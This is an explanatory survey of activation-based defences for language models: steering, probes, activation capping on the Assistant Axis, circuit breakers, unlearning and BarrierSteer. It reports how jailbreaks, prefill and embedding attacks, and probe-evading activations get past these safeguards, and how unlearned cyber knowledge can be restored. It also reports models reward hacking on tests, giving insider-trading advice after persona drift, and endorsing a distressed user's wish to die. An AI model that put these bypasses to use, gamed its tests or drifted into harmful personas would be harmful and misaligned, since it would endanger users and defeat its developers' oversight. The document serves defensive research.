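The comparison of steering methods that Mitra published in June 2026 provides no evidence about which method is best. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left all its empirical results unsupported, including the attack success rates for answers with a supplied opening and the results for a new probe on the response. The comparison covered five set-ups (no defence, constant steering, CAST, AlphaSteer, and steering that a probe on the prompt switches on) and tested them on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, using five types of attack.

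The paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the code. Suppose that a safeguard steers only when a hidden state differs enough from typical harmless states at one layer. An attack that produces a state within the harmless range at that layer will not trigger it. AlphaSteer's formula makes this easy to see. It computes

h′ = h + λΔPh,

where Δ is a learned matrix and P is a matrix that turns typical harmless states into almost zero, so that they receive almost no correction. If harmless states all lie along the first of two axes, P keeps only the second number. The state (5, 0) then gets no correction, even if the request behind it was harmful. Checking every token doesn't help if each state looks harmless.

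This argument is almost true by definition. It shows a possible gap but not how easily an attacker can produce such states, which the experiments were supposed to measure.

A second probe, on the response, can use evidence that wasn't available when the model read the prompt. In Mitra's design, this probe averages the hidden states of the answer's first five tokens. If its score is above 0.5, the system stops the answer and substitutes a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the steering based on the prompt continues. Stopping the answer is simpler than steering at this point, because a steering vector would have to outweigh text that already commits the model to helping. DSAS and CAST can also react to the answer, since DSAS calculates g for every token and CAST's condition can respond to generated text.

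A response probe may learn to recognise opening phrases instead of the harm if its training examples all begin in similar ways. If it reads only the first five tokens, it misses anything harmful that comes later. Checking the whole answer fixes this but gives more chances for false alarms. For example, a probe that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens would stop 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, of harmless 500-token answers if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, but the operator would still need a much stricter threshold or a rule that requires several high scores.

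### Whether a direction is a concept

These methods all work best if a direction in the hidden state corresponds to a concept such as harm or refusal. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic on two parts of it. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector represents more of the same concept, and "composition as addition" means that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts.

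Hewitt's experiments provide counterexamples to both. The vector that steers towards four tasks at four strengths contradicts the first, because increasing its strength changes the behaviour instead of intensifying it. Another experiment contradicts the second, because two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task steered it towards an unrelated third task when added together.

Such results are less strange than they seem, because the layers after the steered one aren't linear. A few ReLU units are enough to produce a similar effect. Let α be the steering strength, and suppose that later units compute

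A = ReLU(α − 1) − 2·ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3).

The output of one group of units, A, is zero up to a steering strength of α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, then falls back to zero by α = 3 and stays there. Another group, B, could follow the same pattern at higher strengths, responding only between α = 3 and α = 5, with its peak at α = 4. If A makes the model refuse and B makes it answer in French, steering at strength 2 produces refusals, while steering at strength 4 produces answers in French.

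A difference between averages might behave better than the vectors with these odd properties, which Hewitt found using gradient descent. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that anyone who considers them more natural should define "natural". He accepts that steering and linear probes often work well, and that some directions may really be linear. The experiments show that a developer has to test an ordinary refusal vector, because the hypothesis can't rule out misbehavior, but they don't show that the vector will misbehave.

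This affects DSAS more than CAST, because CAST adds its vector at one fixed strength, which the developer can test thoroughly, while DSAS can use any strength between zero and the maximum. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the maximum strength widely and found that toxicity generally fell as the maximum rose. But they measured only toxicity and general ability, so they could have missed an unrelated change in behaviour at some intermediate strength. An operator who adds a refusal vector and a style vector at the same layer should also test the two together. Learned nonlinear boundaries, such as those in *BarrierSteer*, don't require a concept to be a single direction.

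### Single neurons as steering vectors

A model already contains many fixed directions. Each neuron in an MLP adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. They, or in some cases an AI agent, chose neurons in open-weight models by looking at the passages that activated each neuron most and at its effect on the output. Steering with these neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods and needed no labelled examples.

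Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which *LangFIR* gives as a reason why neuron-based methods can be unreliable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that what activates a neuron matters less than what it adds. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

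A developer could therefore start steering against a new kind of harm before anyone has collected examples of it. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a conditional system would probably do best with a neuron's vector for the correction and a trained probe to decide when to apply it. Hewitt's warning applies here too, since a developer may need to add the neuron's vector more strongly, or in more contexts, than the model ever does by itself.

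Researchers can also use neurons to check what retraining has done. Shone and Dunlap examined models retrained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to use mechanisms resembling backdoors to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

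## Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

A refusal vector affects whether a model answers a harmful request, but some jailbreaks work by changing the character the model answers as. For example, a model told to play a con artist may give advice that it would normally refuse to give. Models can play such characters because they first learn to predict many kinds of text, including the words of villains, poets and ghosts. Developers then train them to answer as one character, the helpful assistant.

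In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden states of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and found a direction that measures how much a model is acting as its usual assistant. They then built a safeguard that keeps the hidden state from moving too far from the assistant end of that direction.

### Recording 275 characters

Lu and colleagues used a language model to write a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and five instructions for playing each one. They combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, which different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. For each role, they then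 averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector.

In all three models, the role vectors differed most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. When a model answered as itself, its average hidden state lay almost at the professional end of this line, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions of variation.

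The Assistant Axis makes this contrast explicit:

v = (average h when the model answers as itself) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles).

The Assistant Axis, like a refusal vector, is the difference between two average activations. Steering a model along the axis changes its behaviour. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Its normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it, but when they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

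The axis seems to form partly before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which had been trained only to predict text, towards the assistant end of the axis. This made the models' self-descriptions more likely to be those of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals.

### Where the models drifted

Lu and colleagues call movement away from the assistant end "persona drift". To study it, they had another language model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They repeated this with three different models as the user.

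The models stayed mostly within the assistant's range in conversations about coding and writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat on writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. All three models drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The models reacted mainly to the latest message, so the word "drift" is misleading if it suggests a gradual slide. The content of that message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. A model that has left the assistant's range can therefore return to it. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker for insider traders and gave unethical advice. It returned after several practical questions, and it then refused the next harmful request in half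 of the repeated runs.

To test whether position on the axis matters for safety, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39–0.52. First replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Still, position accounts for only about 15–27% of the variation. The role also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Every conversation in this test began with a role, so the correlation doesn't show that a model that drifts during a therapy-like chat becomes equally willing to help with a crime.

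The result for coding may not hold in long sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted a real coding session of 9,643 steps at various points with unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. In 17 of 23 models, the answers scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like style than answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length. The researchers scored the text rather than the activations, and a stated preference for Python does no harm. Still, conversations of 15 turns reveal little about sessions of this length. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested, without access to their activations.

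### A cap that works as a floor

Activation capping changes the hidden state only when it falls too low on the axis. The rule is

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the threshold. Suppose that v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The state (0.5, 3) has h·v = 0.5, which is 1.5 below the threshold. The minimum is therefore −1.5, and subtracting −1.5v moves the state to (2, 3). For (2.6, 3), h·v − τ is 0.6, so the minimum is zero and the state stays as it is. The second number, which could represent the topic, doesn't change in either case.

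Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum value for the state along the axis. Replacing min with max in the rule sets a maximum instead, which suits a direction that represents unwanted behaviour.

Lu and colleagues found they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. A likely reason is that later layers can write the role back into the residual stream after a correction at a single layer. Each capped layer has its own axis and threshold.

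### Choosing the setting

To set the thresholds, Lu and colleagues measured where 912,000 responses fell on the axis. The model answered as itself in some responses and played a role or displayed a particular character trait in others. Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds and got the best results with the 25th. They also varied the number and position of the capped layers in Qwen and Llama.

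| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 |
| Numbers of capped layers tried | 4, 8, 16 | 8, 16, 24 |
| Layers capped in the best setting | 46–53 | 56–71 |
| Threshold in the best setting | 25th percentile | 25th percentile |

The 25th percentile is roughly the average for answers the model gives as itself. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes capping as a light-touch method that acts only when activations leave the normal range. But if ordinary answers are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below this threshold, so the cap would adjust many harmless answers, though usually only slightly.

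### Results on role-play attacks

The main test used 1,100 attack prompts from a collection published in 2023. Each prompt contained an instruction to adopt a persona likely to help with one of 44 kinds of harm, followed by a related question. Without a safeguard, 65.3–88.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The same questions without a persona produced harmful answers 0.5–4.5% of the time.

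In the best setting, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% according to Lu and colleagues, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. This is a relative reduction, so if it applied to the starting rates above, between 26% and 35% of the attacks would still succeed.

Performance did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues ran an additional experiment, with a different axis, in vLLM, a faster program for running language models. Scores were consistently 2–3% lower there than in the program used for the main results. An operator would therefore have to repeat the benchmarks in the software that serves its users.

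The results probably overstate the method's benefits a little, because Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the setting on the same prompts and benchmarks they used to report its performance, and they describe no separate test set. When researchers try many settings, the best score is usually partly luck. Luck can't explain most of the reduction in harm, since the sampling error for 1,100 prompts is at most about 1.5 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also derived the axis from the 275 roles, not from the attacks. The claim that capping doesn't reduce ability is less secure, because one of the benchmarks has only 171 problems, so a small loss could easily go undetected.

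Lu and colleagues also tested the chosen setting on a few longer conversations by replaying the same user messages with the cap on. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious. The uncapped model encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives, while the capped model gave measured answers. In another, a user in distress hinted at suicide. The uncapped Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested seeking contact with other people.

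These few examples suggest that capping can help people who never meant to attack the model, but the users were simulated. A real user would also have reacted to the capped model's different replies. Lu and colleagues don't claim that these replies are the best ones for someone at risk.

### Harmful answers in an assistant's voice

All 1,100 attacks relied on a persona, so they were the kind most likely to move the hidden state along the axis. They also predate capping, so none was designed to defeat it.

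A harmful request doesn't have to involve a persona. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions and clearly defined tasks keep a model near the assistant end of the axis. If someone words a dangerous request this way, the model's state may stay above the threshold. The cap would then do nothing, and the model's ordinary refusals would have to stop the answer.

Two other studies support this concern indirectly. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered a model along a direction other than the Assistant Axis while it acted as an assistant. The model complied with 45% of harmful requests, yet its rating for how evil it sounded stayed at the bottom of the scale. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested many personas on Llama 3.1 8B. A conscientious, agreeable persona was the safest when created with examples in the prompt, but the least safe when created by steering.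 Lu and colleagues had found conscientiousness among the traits most typical of an assistant. Neither study measured positions on the Assistant Axis, so neither shows how often a harmful answer would pass the cap.

The axis may also measure something broader than the assistant's character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a scale, without treating it as the one true assistant direction. Its results suggest that the difference between the assistant and a role partly overlaps, in a model's representations, with the difference between the assistant and a story. A floor on the axis could therefore make a model worse at fiction, or at role-play that a user has good reason to want. None of the four benchmarks tests creative writing.

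### Thresholds in other languages

Lu and colleagues calibrated the cap in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, November 2026) repeated the extraction of the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, so chance differences between runs explain little of the difference between English and the other languages.

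The threshold carried over even less well. When the model answered as itself in English, its average state was above the threshold, so a cap would not change it, but in all 30 other languages that state was below the English threshold. With τ = 2, for example, the cap would move an ordinary state of (1.4, 3) to (2, 3) although nothing was wrong. The shortfall tended to be largest in languages with little text on the web.

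Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but didn't test capping in the other languages, so its effect on the answers is unknown. It could make ordinary replies worse, but it could also add protection in languages with less training data, where earlier research found that jailbreaks succeed more often.

Their steering experiment suggests that the direction transfers between languages better than the threshold does. They translated a well-known role-play jailbreak into nine languages and combined it with 315 harmful requests in each language. Strong steering towards the assistant end lowered the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. An operator might therefore keep the English axis and recalibrate only the threshold, though conversations that mix languages would still be a problem.

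### Capping other behaviour, and use in products

Capping also works as an upper limit. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and limited how far its hidden state could go along a direction associated with cheating. The share of problems on which it cheated fell from 27% to 3% or less, and the number of ordinary problems it solved did not change significantly.

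Simpler methods did at least as well. Written instructions against reward hacking lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an optimised steering vector at constant strength lowered it to zero. Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less reliable under deliberate attack and in long sessions, where software may shorten the earlier text. Lu and colleagues didn't test capping on the Assistant Axis against a protective prompt, an input filter or retraining, so it isn't clear which would reduce role-play jailbreaks most with comparable drawbacks.

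No developer appears to have announced a product that uses activation capping. Anthropic offers a public research demonstration, built with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, where visitors can compare a standard model with a capped one. Lu and colleagues describe production use as an open challenge. They didn't test any of the leading commercial models, and they switched off Qwen's ability to reason at length before answering. Meek and colleagues have since applied a cap to reasoning, but only in one model and along a different direction.

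## Circuit breakers, which write the correction into the weights

Circuit breakers, like activation caps, target a model's activations, but they do so through retraining. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained language models to disrupt their own activations when they start to produce harmful text.

### Training a model to refuse

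In its simplest form, refusal training means fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. For a request x and a refusal made up of the tokens y_1 to y_n, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}),

which is small when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability. Developers usually add preference training, in which people or another model compare two replies to the same prompt and training makes the better one more likely.

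The loss in refusal training depends only on the text of the reply, and the training mostly affects the first few tokens. The model can still write the harmful answer, and an attack that gets past the opening can elicit it. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the refusal-trained model Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with 12.4% of harmful requests, and with 84.9% when the attacker also supplied the first words of the answer.

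R2D2 is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes it comply. GCG succeeded in 7.8% of attempts against R2D2, compared with 88.7% against an ordinary refusal-trained Mistral. But PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded against R2D2 in 59.9% of attempts. Image classifiers trained on one kind of perturbation are similarly vulnerable to other kinds.

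### Perturbing activations during training

Searching for attack prompts is slow because text consists of separate tokens, and software can't change a word by 1% to see whether the attack improves. It can make small changes to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the network, or to the activations of a later layer. Latent adversarial training changes those later activations. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, a 2024 paper, applied the method to the residual streams of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method's advantage is that developers only need to find activations that lead to a failure, not a prompt that causes one.

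*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a version in which each training example consists of a prompt x, a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. Let f be the part of the model before the perturbed layer and g the part after it. The software looks for a perturbation δ, with an ℓ2 norm below 6, that raises

L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

A high value means that the harmless reply has become unlikely and the harmful one likely. Training then changes the weights to lower that value. This is the same min-max problem as in image classification, except that the perturbations are applied to hidden states instead of pixels. Finding each perturbation took 16 steps, and training lasted 500 steps.

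Latent adversarial training and steering both add a vector to the hidden state. Steering does so to improve the model's behavior. Latent adversarial training adds a vector that makes the model behave worse, only during training, and adjusts the weights until the model resists this perturbation. Developers still have to choose the size of the perturbations and which layers to perturb, and the model may not withstand larger perturbations or ones at other layers.

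### The two losses of a circuit breaker

Zou and colleagues trained the model without a simulated attacker. They reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but the model has to pass through certain hidden states to write it. If training disrupts those states, the developer doesn't have to anticipate the prompts.

Their method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, refusals. Llama 3 would normally refuse the requests behind the harmful answers, so Zou and colleagues removed requests from the circuit breaker set and kept the answers. Given the answers alone, Llama 3 produced the hidden states of a model that was already complying.

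The software runs each text through a frozen copy of the original model, which gives the hidden state h, and through the model in training, which gives h′. For harmful text, it computes the rerouting loss

L_s = ReLU( (h·h′) / (|h||h′|) ).

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two states. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the ReLU stops the loss from falling below 0. For harmless text, the retain loss is the distance between the states, L_r = |h − h′|. Training lowers c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, where the coefficients c_s and c_r set how much each loss counts.

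For example, suppose the original model represents a harmful answer as h = (3, 4). If the model in training represents it as h′ = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, so the loss is 0.96. If h′ is (−4, 3) instead, the similarity and the loss are both zero. For a harmless text with h = (1, 2) and h′ = (1, 2.5), the retain loss is 0.5, and training pulls h′ back towards (1, 2).

For Llama 3, c_s, the weight on disrupting harmful states, fell from about 10 to 5 during training, while c_r, the weight on preserving harmless ones, rose from about 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

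A circuit breaker is a form of retraining guided by activations. Training changes the model through a low-rank adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin trained matrices, B and A, and the layer computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx. After training, the developer can add BA to W once, save the result, and discard the frozen copy and the losses. The finished model has no detector, threshold or stored direction, and it uses the same amount of computation per token as the original.

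The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, so the result may be incoherent text. Zou and colleagues gave the retrained Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer and found that its activations turned sharply away from the original model's from layer 10 onwards, before it had generated any tokens. The activations often became much larger too. They suggested that a probe could detect this change, stop the reply and show the user a clear message, which would add a runtime safeguard to the retrained model.

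### The original results

The table shows attack success rates from the 2024 paper, along with two measures of side effects. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10. The refusal rates are for 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4.

| Test | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, adversarial training (R2D2) | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, refusal training | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
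|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Supplied opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering towards compliance | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
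| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

Circuit breakers did much better than adversarial training on most attacks, with fewer refusals and almost no loss of quality. R2D2, the adversarially trained model, did better only on GCG, the attack used in its training, and on requests in other languages. R2D2 was also fine-tuned differently, so not all of the difference comes from the safeguard. Circuit breakers also depend on their training data. A model trained on one category of harm was most robust in that category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime generalized less well to others.

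Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with an activation-level safeguard built from the same data. They trained a small neural network as a probe on the original model's activations and stopped the reply if the probe flagged any token. They set its threshold so that both methods refused about the same share of harmless requests.

| Average attack success rate in five tests | Mistral | Llama 3 |
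|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With the probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Changing the weights worked better on average, although the probe beat it in two of the five tests on Mistral. The tests were also easier for the probe, because no attacker knew about it or tried to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers got past this kind of defence by searching for a harmful answer whose activations looked harmless.

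### Stronger attacks and the cost in refusals

In the original evaluation, an attack on embeddings succeeded in 15.7% of attempts against Mistral and 9.6% against Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler soon reached 100% on both models by making three changes to the attack (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). As with the test-time defences for image classifiers, the first evaluation had used too weak an attack.

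An API accepts only text, so an attacker needs the weights to alter embeddings. The result therefore matters most for openly released models. *JULI*, a 2025 paper on jailbreaks, found that a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 still resisted most existing attacks. The two attacks that drew out the most harmful replies both needed more access than an API gives. This is consistent with the defence making attacks harder without removing the model's ability to answer.

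Resistance to known attacks is limited evidence of robustness, even for a model behind an API. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing new defences on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts that worked against earlier models, and they recommend using human attackers as well as automated ones. Zou and colleagues did more than test fixed prompts, since several of their attacks searched for weaknesses in the defended model itself. But they made their claims only for conversations with a single user message, which leaves out attacks that build up over several messages.

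The increase in refusals is also easy to underestimate. The rise from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 means 20 more refusals among the 500 harmless requests, or one in 25. Common tests could miss some of these refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, measures over-refusal by searching replies for typical refusal phrases, so it would count a garbled reply as an answer. Zou and colleagues also checked how predictable the text was, to catch such replies. *Fail-Closed Alignment* takes some of its harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of requests that only sound dangerous. Zou and colleagues had put XSTest in their retain set, so a good score on it would be weak evidence of how their models treat unfamiliar requests.

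### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Circuit breakers grew out of RMU, a method for unlearning, or retraining meant to remove knowledge from a model. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 study, found that this mostly floods the residual stream with "junk". Removing it made the model coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

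Shone and Dunlap, of the Anthropic Fellows programme, reported in November 2026 that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge too. They examined publicly released models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the evidence in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

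In the usual test, the model chooses a letter from A to D. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

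This test alone is not conclusive, because a model might recognise a plausible answer from its wording. Looking inside the models gave stronger evidence. Four methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seemed to block the answer near the output, after it had appeared partway through the layers. Other methods worked like a backdoor, disrupting the model's computation whenever cybersecurity text appeared. They included the methods that looked most successful on the usual test.

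Shone and Dunlap reversed some of these effects with small changes. In several models, returning a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some correct answers back in first place. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the hidden states for cybersecurity questions in one direction. Removing only that shift raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a shift can't teach a model the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

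A low score can also mean that a method has done too much. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled WMDP-cyber questions weren't dangerous, such as one about the command that changes a file's permissions. The model in that study initially scored 58%. If it lost only the dangerous knowledge, it would guess on 108 questions and keep its usual accuracy on the other 20, for a score of

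(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 30%.

A score of 25% would suggest that the model could no longer use harmless knowledge either, as one would expect if every mention of cybersecurity triggered a disruption.

Runtime methods show even more clearly that a low WMDP score doesn't prove the knowledge was removed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered the WMDP-cyber score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 43.10% to 26.47% by redirecting activations. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by less than a point. The method didn't change the weights, so they still contained all the model's original knowledge.

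Other researchers have recovered knowledge without looking inside the model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues did so with jailbreaks that others had reported as ineffective against unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. They succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). In a 2024 experiment that 新智元 also describes, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some supposedly forgotten facts. Accuracy on other forgotten facts, which the models couldn't have worked out from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level.

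*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) proposes that unlearned knowledge is recoverable partly because unlearning methods overlook the embedding layer. As a possible remedy, it adds a step that edits this layer.

Circuit breakers probably leave harmful knowledge in the weights as well. Training pushes the model's activations away from the original ones, which doesn't require erasing any knowledge, and the enlarged activations resemble the meaningless activations that RMU produces. For a model behind an API, hiding the knowledge may be enough if the block withstands users' prompts. But someone with the weights can look for a way to undo the block.

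### Who can switch the safeguard off

Once a developer has merged a circuit breaker into the weights, every user gets the same behaviour. This is awkward for knowledge with legitimate uses, because a security team may need an explanation of a software flaw that the operator wouldn't give to an anonymous user. With a probe or a steering vector, the operator can raise the threshold or switch off the correction for that team alone. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research by the company AE Studio that similarly aims to limit dangerous capabilities while letting trusted users keep access to them.

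An operator could also keep the circuit breaker's adapter separate from the model's weights and leave it out for approved users. But the safeguard would then depend on the serving software again, and each protected request would need slightly more computation. Adjusting the circuit breaker might take only another twenty minutes of training for a small model, so most of the work would probably be repeating the safety and quality tests.

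When a developer releases the weights, a merged circuit breaker stays in place by default, unlike a probe, cap or steering vector. It protects against people who use the model as they find it. It offers less protection against people who want to remove it, because once one person publishes an altered copy, others can use it. Harabor and colleagues note that some models with their refusals removed have millions of downloads.

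A company that keeps its weights private can use both methods, as Zou and colleagues suggest. It would have to train the probe on the circuit-breaker model, because retraining was meant to change the harmful activations that an older probe had learned to recognise.

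## BarrierSteer and the limits of its guarantee

Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with a probe that stops a harmful reply, but not with a safeguard that corrects the hidden state and lets the reply continue. Tran, Verma and colleagues made that comparison in *BarrierSteer* (2026). Their method, also called BarrierSteer, learns which hidden states occur in harmful answers and pushes the model's hidden state away from them as the model writes. The method comes with a theorem that adapts an idea from robotics.

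### Control barrier functions

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains that engineers specify regions a robot must never enter and design a controller that provably keeps it out of them, because they can't list every dangerous thing the robot might do. A control barrier function b(h) describes such a limit with a single number, which is zero or positive when the state h is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot that must stay at least one metre from a wall, b could be its distance from the wall minus one metre.

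To keep the system in the safe region, the controller must choose a movement u for which

∇b(h)·u + α·b(h) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇b(h) points in the direction in which b rises fastest, so ∇b(h)·u is the rate at which the movement u changes b. The condition lets b fall quickly well inside the safe region, where b is large, but does not let it fall at the boundary, where b is zero. Outside the region, b is negative and the condition forces it to rise. The positive constant α sets how fast b may fall inside the region and how fast it must rise outside.

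For a system that moves in separate steps of length Δt, *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) gives the condition as b(next state) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·b(current state). If αΔt is 0.1, a robot's b may fall by at most 0.2 in the next step when b is 2, and by at most 0.01 when b is 0.1.

A robot's designers can often work out b from geometry, but BarrierSteer has to learn it from examples.

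### Labels and training

Tran and colleagues applied nine kinds of attack to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. A separate classifier labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers recorded the hidden state at layer 20 for every token of an answer and gave it the label of the whole answer. This produced about 2.75 million labelled states for each of four models.

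The labels are crude, because the harmless opening words of an unsafe answer also count as unsafe. The hidden state at those words also reflects the prompt and may already show where the answer is heading, which makes this less of a problem. Unsafe answers supplied 54% of the states for Ministral-8B, but less than 4% for Llama 2, which resisted most of the attacks.

Four small neural networks, b_1 to b_4, each learn a barrier. Training lowers the loss

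L = Σ_safe Σ_k max(0, −b_k(h)) + λ·Σ_unsafe max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε),

where λ sets the weight on unsafe states and ε is a margin. A safe state adds to the loss whenever any barrier is negative. An unsafe state adds nothing as long as one barrier is at or below −ε, so different barriers can cover different kinds of harm. Suppose that two barriers score a state 0.4 and −0.3, with ε = 0.1. If the state is safe, it adds 0.3 to the loss. If it is unsafe, it adds nothing.

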